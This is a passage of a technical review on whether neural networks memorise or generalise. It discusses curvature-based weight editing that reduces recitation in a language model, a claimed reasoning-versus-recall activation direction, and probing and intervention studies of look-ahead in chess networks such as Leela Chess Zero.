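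| What the direction helps with | Texts that use it, out of 1,000 | Curvature for each of those texts | Average curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Reciting one speech | 1 | 50 | 0.05 |
| Adding numbers | 20 | 2 | 0.04 |

The exact calculation would be far too large for a language model, so the researchers used an approximation. They ran about 20 million tokens through OLMo-2 7B, an open model with seven billion weights. They then split its tables of weights into components, each of which responds to one pattern of incoming activity and produces one pattern of output. The estimated average curvature of a component is

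Π = λ × μ,

where μ measures how strongly the input pattern occurs in the data and λ how strongly the output pattern affects the loss. In three of the model's 32 layers, they kept the components with the highest curvature until these made up 60% of the total, and set the others to zero. If a small table had λ values of 3 and 1 and μ values of 4 and 1, its four components would have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1. The edit would keep only the first, because 12 is 60% of 20.

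The edit reduced the share of a set of memorised training passages that the model completed word for word from 99.9% to 3.4%. For famous quotations, which the researchers hadn't used to choose the settings, the rate fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. An earlier method, which uses examples of memorised text to learn which weights to switch off, did nearly as well on the training passages (6.0%), but the model still completed 60% of the quotations. The edit also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8.

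They also edited an image classifier that had trained with random labels on 10% of its photographs. The edit reduced the share of random labels it reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5%. Its accuracy on the true labels of the same photographs rose from 10.5% to 66.5%, even though it had never seen those labels. As in Du and colleagues' addition network, the memorised answer had been masking a better one. Accuracy on new photographs also rose, from 67.0% to 71.7%.

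A simpler edit, which removes the smallest components of the weights without using any data, did about as well on the seven-billion-weight model. It cut recitation to 3.0% for training passages and 17.5% for quotations. It worked less well on quotations in a smaller language model, and it recovered fewer true labels in the image classifier. Measuring curvature therefore seems to help, but much of the effect doesn't depend on it.

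The language model's abilities suffered to very different degrees:

| Task | Share of the original score left after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Questions about facts without a source | 74–86% |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It changed by a few points at most on the most common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% on the chief executives of companies. In mathematics, the damage could be limited to the calculation. In a problem about the total number of sheep in three cities, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original model, down to 20 + 80 + 160, but then answered 220 instead of 260.

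Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the model had memorised its arithmetic, because the removed components might have carried out precise calculations that few texts need. In the table of invented numbers, adding has an average curvature as low as reciting one speech, although 20 different texts use the same adding procedure. The method separates common from uncommon uses of the weights, and an uncommon use can still be general. A tester could check by measuring curvature on a collection of mostly sums. Components of a general procedure should then have high average curvature, while those that store the answer to a single sum should still have low average curvature.

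The scores for logical reasoning need careful interpretation too, because the model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. In the researchers' example of an improvement, the edited model correctly evaluates "False or not (True) and False" as False, but wrongly states in its working that "False or not (True)" is true. The edit also suppresses memories without necessarily erasing them. When the researchers varied the position of the prompt, the average length of text that the edited model recited rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens.

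Average curvature can't identify which individual texts a model has memorised. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) found a similar limit with a related measure, the curvature of the loss as the input changes. This measure could detect when an image generator started memorising during training, but it didn't reflect how often the generator copied a particular image. To assess that, the paper compares models trained with and without the image.

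### The claim that one direction separates reasoning from recall

A much simpler picture comes from Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They collected questions that need reasoning, such as (5 + 2) × 3, and questions that need memory, such as the capital of the USA. At each layer, they calculated

**r** = average activity on reasoning questions − average activity on memory questions,

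using the activity at the last token of the question. This gives a direction in the space of possible activity. In four models with seven to nine billion weights, it separated the two kinds of question across several subjects and languages. GPT-4o had also rated how much reasoning each question in one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, required, and these ratings matched the position along the direction well (correlations of 0.84 and 0.75 in the two models reported).

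To test whether the direction affects the answers, they changed the activity **h** to

**h**′ = **h** + α**r**,

with a positive α for reasoning questions and a negative one for memory questions. They chose the size of α on separate validation questions. The table gives the percentage of right answers before and after.

| Model | MMLU-Pro, memory questions | MMLU-Pro, reasoning questions | GSM8K (school mathematics) | PopQA (facts) |
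|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 41.1 → 48.3 | 24.2 → 33.5 | 49.0 → 53.1 | 33.4 → 35.6 |
| Gemma2-9B | 37.5 → 50.1 | 29.2 → 44.7 | 61.9 → 63.5 | 29.2 → 30.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8 → 43.6 | 20.8 → 21.7 | 35.1 → 36.2 | 30.1 → 30.9 |
| OLMo2-7B | 19.4 → 25.0 | 11.3 → 16.5 | 11.5 → 12.3 | 19.2 → 20.1 |

The changes all go the right way, but most are small outside MMLU-Pro, which is multiple choice. Testing a random direction, with α chosen in the same way, would show how much of the gain comes from the choice of α. This baseline matters even more for another result, in which the researchers intervened on 184 questions that LLaMA3-8B had got wrong and for which its activity lay on the unexpected side. The model then got 21% of them right, but its score could only rise from zero, and guessing among ten options would already give about 10%.

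Moving the models' internal activity away from reasoning hurt their performance more on the altered problems of GSM-Symbolic than on the GSM8K originals. Hong and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had memorised some of GSM8K. This is reasonable, but if the altered problems are slightly harder for other reasons, any disturbance might hurt performance more on them.

The direction comes from comparing questions about facts with questions that need several steps, but a model can memorise the answer to a mathematics problem or work out a fact from other facts. The direction may therefore reflect the questions' subject or wording, regardless of whether the model recalls the answers or works them out.

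*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) tested this with 200 mathematics questions and 200 factual ones of similar length. In Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, a single direction in the network's activity sorted 99.75% of held-out questions correctly, as many as a probe that used all 1,024 dimensions. But a classifier that only counted how often each word appeared in a question, without using the model, got 96%. Length alone gave 65%, and a probe trained on shuffled labels got 49%. The direction does separate the two kinds of question, but vocabulary could account for most of the separation.

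Nabi then compared the model with a public version that had gone through reinforcement learning on mathematics. A newly calculated direction still sorted the questions almost perfectly, but it differed from the old one. The cosine between the two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged 0.45 over the layers, an angle of about 63 degrees. In the middle layers, it fell as low as 0.17. The change matters for training methods that calculate the direction once and keep it fixed during reinforcement learning.

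Nabi fairly concludes that the direction isn't stable, although part of it survives retraining. Two random directions with 1,024 numbers each would typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. Many different directions can also separate the questions equally well. Even in the original model, two ways of calculating the direction had an average cosine of only 0.85. A more practical test would be to apply the old direction to the retrained model and count how many questions it still sorts correctly.

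The study weakens the interpretation of the direction as a switch between reasoning and memory, though it compares only two versions of one small model. It doesn't test the causal part of Hong and colleagues' claim, because it didn't change the activity to see whether the answers changed. A researcher could test that part on Du and colleagues' addition network, where all the problems look alike and the memorised ones are known. If a single direction controls recall, moving the activity along it should change the answer 7143 back to 5485 and have the same effect on the other memorised sums. Du and colleagues' results make this seem unlikely, because the network stored its wrong answers through small changes to units that it also used for addition.

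## A worked case: stored positions or tactical motifs in chess networks

Chess networks are a useful case for combining these methods because researchers have tested their behaviour, probed their activity and intervened on it. Chess is also a much richer task than addition. A hard chess position is complex in both senses, because no short rule gives the best move and proving that the move is best can take many steps.

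In chess, two players take turns moving pieces on a board of 64 squares, and each type of piece moves in its own way. An attack on the king is called check, and the player must answer it at once. If the player can't, it is checkmate and the game ends. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so there are roughly 30¹⁰ (590 trillion) possible sequences of five moves by each player. Most of these sequences contain bad moves, but even a network trained on half a billion positions will mostly face positions it has not seen once the opening is over.

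Many of these positions still share tactical motifs. In a fork, for example, a knight attacks both the king and the queen. The king has to get out of check, so the knight can then take the queen. This motif has slots for the attacker, the two targets and their squares. Chess also has exact rules, so a program can check whether any move is legal, and a tester can change the starting position without changing the rules.

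### Legal moves and strong moves on unfamiliar boards

Chess960 does almost exactly this. It shuffles the pieces on each player's back rank, with Black's arrangement mirroring White's, and keeps the pawns where they are. The king must start between the two rooks, and the two bishops must stand on squares of different colours. This leaves 960 starting positions, and memorised openings are of little use in the 959 that differ from ordinary chess.

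Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a transformer with 270 million weights to imitate the moves of Stockfish, a leading chess program that searches through possible continuations. The network takes the current board and outputs a move without searching, and nothing forces that move to be legal. Before training, they removed from about 528 million positions the 2.5 million in which promotion (turning a pawn that reaches the far side into another piece) had produced an unusual set of pieces, such as three white queens or two bishops on squares of the same colour. They then tested the network on boards like those and on stranger ones.

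| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish | One of Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56% | 94% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 71% | 97% |
| Puzzles with an unusual set of pieces | 99.6% | 68% | 93% |
| Game positions with too many pieces of one type | 97% | 30% | 43% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96% | 23% | 89% |
| 3–15 white knights, 2–4 white rooks and two kings | 90% | 2% | 14% |

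Making legal moves from Chess960 starting positions is weak evidence that the network knows the rules. A program that always moved the king's pawn two squares would score 100%, because that move is legal in all 960 positions. The 89% in the last column is also close to chance. Mészáros and colleagues point out that neither Stockfish nor the network moves a pawn one square in these positions. That leaves at most 12 moves, and a random choice among 12 would be in Stockfish's top ten 83% of the time. The network does beat chance at matching Stockfish's first choice (23% against 8%).

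The boards full of knights are better evidence about whether the network learned the rules. Nothing in training looked like them, and a network that only copied moves from similar positions would often land on an occupied square or move a piece that wasn't there. The moves this network chose were poor by Stockfish's standards, though. By a rough estimate, a board with nine knights and three rooks has about 70 legal moves, so random legal moves would also score the 14% in the last column. But with so many extra pieces, dozens of moves may win, so counting how many of the network's moves keep the win would be a fairer test of strength.

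The puzzles avoid this problem because only one move is good. The network fully solved 54.7% of puzzles with an unusual set of pieces, compared with 58.8% of ordinary puzzles. It made only four illegal moves in 1,000 puzzles. In each case, it moved a piece that was shielding its own king, but in a way that piece normally moves. The results are good evidence against lookup, since no training position had such a set of pieces, but weaker evidence for general tactics, because a third queen in the corner may leave a familiar motif untouched.

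Whole games show a clearer loss of strength. The researchers held tournaments against weakened versions of Stockfish and calculated Elo ratings, in which a player rated *d* points above an opponent should score

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

of the points. In standard chess, the network was 115 points above Stockfish's level 2, which corresponds to a score of 66%. In Chess960, it was 124 points below the same level, or 33%. Stockfish had played the first ten moves for both sides in the Chess960 games, so the network's trouble can't be limited to the opening moves themselves. The standard games began from well-known openings, however, and the network may have done better there because it had trained on many positions that follow from them.

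The loss almost disappeared against the people and programs on the website Lichess. The network was better than 48.5% of players at standard chess and 42.9% at Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on familiar patterns and memorised openings, while Stockfish searches in the same way in both games. This seems likely, although the researchers couldn't control who played against the network. A tester who compared it only with people would have missed most of the loss.

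The network did worst at Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing them all. About 96% of its moves were legal, but it came last in the tournament. It won 31 of its 250 games as White and 45 as Black, according to the table of results (the paper's text gives 76 for Black, which is the total for both colours). The researchers think the network adapted somewhat, because it readily captured pawns as Black. But capturing is usually good in ordinary chess too, so a habit learned there would produce the same play.

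### Human concepts in 240 Chess960 positions

A network could play worse in Chess960 and still represent the same strategic ideas. To look for these ideas, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, collected 240 Chess960 positions. Strong players chose 40 to illustrate each of six concepts: the knight outpost (a knight deep in enemy territory, protected by a pawn), control of the centre, pawn play in the centre, pawn advances on the left side of the board, pawn advances on the right side, and open lines for long-range pieces.

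The researchers trained probes on 1,500 labelled positions from standard chess and tested them on both kinds of position. The network was another transformer with 270 million weights, which plays standard chess at grandmaster level. The table gives results for the most accurate of the three types of probe. Guessing would score 50%.

| Concept | Trained and tested on standard chess | Trained on standard chess, tested on Chess960 | Trained and tested on Chess960 |
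|---|---|---|---|
| Left-side pawn advance | 83% | 77% | 74% |
| Right-side pawn advance | 85% | 76% | 69% |
| Control of the centre | 77% | 73% | 75% |
| Knight outpost | 84% | 72% | 72% |
| Open lines | 78% | 71% | 66% |
| Pawn play in the centre | 86% | 75% | 76% |

Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns and lacks an abstract understanding of the concepts. They report a fall of 10% to 20% from standard chess to Chess960, but 14 of the 18 falls across the three types of probe are under 10 percentage points, and none reaches 12.

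The last column makes their conclusion doubtful. Probes trained on standard chess averaged 74% on Chess960, while probes trained on Chess960 averaged 72%. If the network represented an outpost differently in Chess960, the probes trained on Chess960 should have done clearly better. They had far fewer training positions, which probably lowered their scores, so the comparison doesn't prove that the representation is the same. The Chess960 positions may also be harder to classify for reasons unrelated to the network. To check this, the annotators could label new standard positions in the same way as the Chess960 ones.

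We can't conclude much about individual concepts from such a small set. With 40 positions that show a concept and 40 that don't, chance typically moves a probe's score by about five percentage points, so the four-point fall for control of the centre could easily be luck. The evidence for a general fall is stronger, because scores fell for all six concepts. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, that would happen by luck only once in 64 times.

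The probes also became less accurate deeper in the network, typically falling from 70–85% in layers 2 to 5 to 50–65% by layer 15 of 18. The researchers describe this as a drift towards "alien" representations. A simpler explanation is that early layers still contain most of the board, so a probe can work out where the pawns and knights are, while late layers keep mainly what the network needs to output a move. A probe trained on the board alone, or on an untrained network, would show how much of the early accuracy comes from the input. Without an intervention, the results also don't show whether the network uses any of the six concepts when it chooses a move.

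### Future moves inside Leela Chess Zero

Interventions on another network, Leela Chess Zero, provide the best evidence that a chess network does more than recognise familiar boards. Leela normally guides a search program, but Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the part that proposes moves, without the search, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. This part has 15 layers and 109 million weights, and it treats each square as a token, so researchers can examine its activity one square at a time.

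In one of the puzzles, Black's king is in the corner on h8. White's knight moves to g6 and gives check. Black has to take it with the pawn from h7, which opens the column in front of the king, and White's rook moves to h4 and gives checkmate. Counting each player's turn as one move, the knight's move is the first and the rook's is the third. A network could choose the knight move based only on how the position looks, or by calculating ahead to the rook's checkmate on h4.

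The researchers began with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess. They dropped those that a weaker network could solve and those that Leela couldn't, which left 22,500. They then ran three tests:

- **Replacing activity on one square.** They made a small change to each board that altered Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network, and copied activity from the altered board into the original run. Replacing the activity on the third move's destination (h4 in the example) at layer 10 lowered the log-odds of the right first move, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by 1.88 on average. That would take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the first move's destination, the most important other square in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.
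- **Blocking a route.** One attention head in layer 12 often copies information from the third move's destination to the first move's. Blocking that single connection lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than blocking the head's other 4,095 connections together.
- **Reading the third move.** A probe identified the third move's destination with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe scored 15% on a network with random weights.

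They also found heads that follow the moves of a particular piece, such as a knight or a rook. They stopped the heads for the piece that made the third move from carrying information out of its destination square. In puzzles with further moves to come, this lowered the log-odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect, so the drop doesn't come from general disruption. Leela seems to use the same heads to work out where a rook can go now and where it could go after a future move.

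Leela can apparently do this over longer sequences. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found effects for the fifth move and weak ones for the seventh. The head in layer 12 responded most to one pattern, in which a piece lands on a square, the opponent captures it there, and the player then moves somewhere else. The pattern mattered whether it began on the first move or later. That looks like a motif whose squares and place in the sequence can vary. In positions with two about equally good first moves, disturbing the third move of one line often made Leela favour the other line, so its computation covers more than one continuation.

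### Solutions that the last layers reject

Jenner and colleagues tested only puzzles that Leela solved. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined Leela's failures by reading off the move each layer would choose. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer chose the right move but the final output was wrong. Leela still showed signs of look-ahead in these puzzles. In 61.6% of them, blocking the connection Jenner and colleagues had found had a larger effect than blocking all the others in that head. Probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

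About 87% of the lost solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases Leela played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that the last layers favour safe play, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these puzzles. When they shifted the activity in layer 13 so that the opponent's threats counted for less, Leela solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had failed.

Part of that recovery may be luck, because most of the solutions are checks and captures, and any push towards attacking moves will find some of them. In a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the same shift solved 62.4% of the puzzles that an earlier layer had solved and 34.4% of those that no layer had solved, where there was no earlier solution to recover. The difference supports the researchers' explanation. Leela's failure on a puzzle is therefore weak evidence that it can't work out the solution.

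### Look-ahead or a long pattern?

In *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, the chess player p.b. (2024) argues that all of Jenner and colleagues' results are also consistent with Leela recognising patterns that span several moves. In this view, Leela has learned that moving the knight to g6 is often good when the king is on h8, another piece covers the king's escape square and a rook is ready to reach the open column. With more training, it learns exceptions, such as when a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the rook.

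Such a network also has to compute whether the rook can reach h4. Disturbing the activity at h4 would therefore spoil its choice of move, and a probe could read the rook's move from that activity. But the network lacks a general method for trying out moves and evaluating the results, so it should fail on a combination whose pattern was absent from training. The addition networks of Du and colleagues lend some support to this objection, because their memorised answers also depended on intermediate values.

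In the exchange *What is the difference between multi-move pattern recognition and lookahead/search?*, one of the paper's authors replied that the two descriptions are ends of a spectrum. A network might know the pattern only for those exact squares, or also in mirror image, or for any rook checkmate that a piece can block. The author guessed that Leela is somewhere in the middle, and argued that the attention heads point to mechanisms that many kinds of position share. p.b. accepted that there may be no sharp boundary, but answered that a broad pattern is still a pattern. Look-ahead, p.b. argued, gives near certainty even about a checkmate the player has never seen.

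The objection is right about the interventions. They show which information Leela uses, but every motif in the puzzles may have been common in its training. The results also show signs of specialisation. In 83% of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, the first two moves went to the same square, mostly because of sacrifices, and the effects were weaker in the rest. Cruz found that no attention head mattered much in puzzles where the opponent's reply went to a different square from the first move. He also says his results can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

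But the reply is right that a pattern which works for many squares and pieces, and at different points in a sequence, is very different from a stored position. Both sides accept that Leela has learned something more general than individual boards, and they mostly disagree about how general its motifs are.

### The verdict on each explanation

| Explanation | Verdict for chess networks | Main evidence |
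|---|---|---|
| Lookup of positions | Ruled out as a general explanation, possible in openings | Puzzles with sets of pieces that were absent from training |
| Similarity to stored positions | Unlikely for the rules, possible for strategy | Mostly legal moves on boards full of knights, but weaker play in Chess960 |
| Local rules of thumb | Well supported as part of the explanation | Leela's late preference for safe moves |
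| Abstract motifs | Supported for piece movement and some forcing sequences, with unknown breadth | Heads that Leela reuses for present and future moves |
| Mixture | The best fit | Leela's general mechanisms can find a move that its rules of thumb reject |

The evidence comes from three networks trained in different ways, so it doesn't establish that any one of them has all these properties. These studies intervened only on Leela's network, and none of them tested it on Chess960.

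### The missing experiment

None of these studies removed a tactical motif from training. p.b. proposed such a test for a network that learns both to choose moves and to predict whether a position leads to a forced checkmate. Researchers would remove one motif from the checkmate training but keep it in the move training. A network that looks ahead could follow its own moves to the end and recognise the checkmate, while a pattern recogniser would miss it. p.b. expected a score near zero. p.b.'s opponent in the debate expected success with a narrow motif but was less sure about a broad one. The opponent also warned that the result would depend on how much of the network the two predictions share.

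A more direct version would remove the motif from all the training data. Mészáros and colleagues have already filtered half a billion positions by their pieces and trained a network on the rest, so the method is practical. Researchers would remove every position whose best move depends on the knight sacrifice and rook checkmate, including positions a few moves earlier. They would keep other sacrifices, other rook checkmates and ordinary knight moves, so the network still learns each component. As a matched control, they would train a second network on data with the same number of other tactical positions removed.

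The test would use pairs of boards that differ only in whether Black has a bishop on d2. The sacrifice wins only when the bishop is absent.

| Network trained without the motif | Board without the bishop | Board with the bishop |
|---|---|---|
| Needs to have seen the pattern | Misses the sacrifice | Avoids the sacrifice |
| Has a general liking for sacrifices | Plays the sacrifice | Plays the sacrifice |
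| Looks ahead | Plays the sacrifice | Avoids the sacrifice |

If the network chose correctly on both boards, the researchers could disturb its activity on h4 to check that the choice depended on the rook's future move. They could then repeat the training, removing more examples each time, first the checkmate on h4, then every checkmate in that column after a sacrifice, then every rook checkmate after a sacrifice. They could measure how general the network's motif was by how much they had to remove before it began to fail while the control still succeeded.
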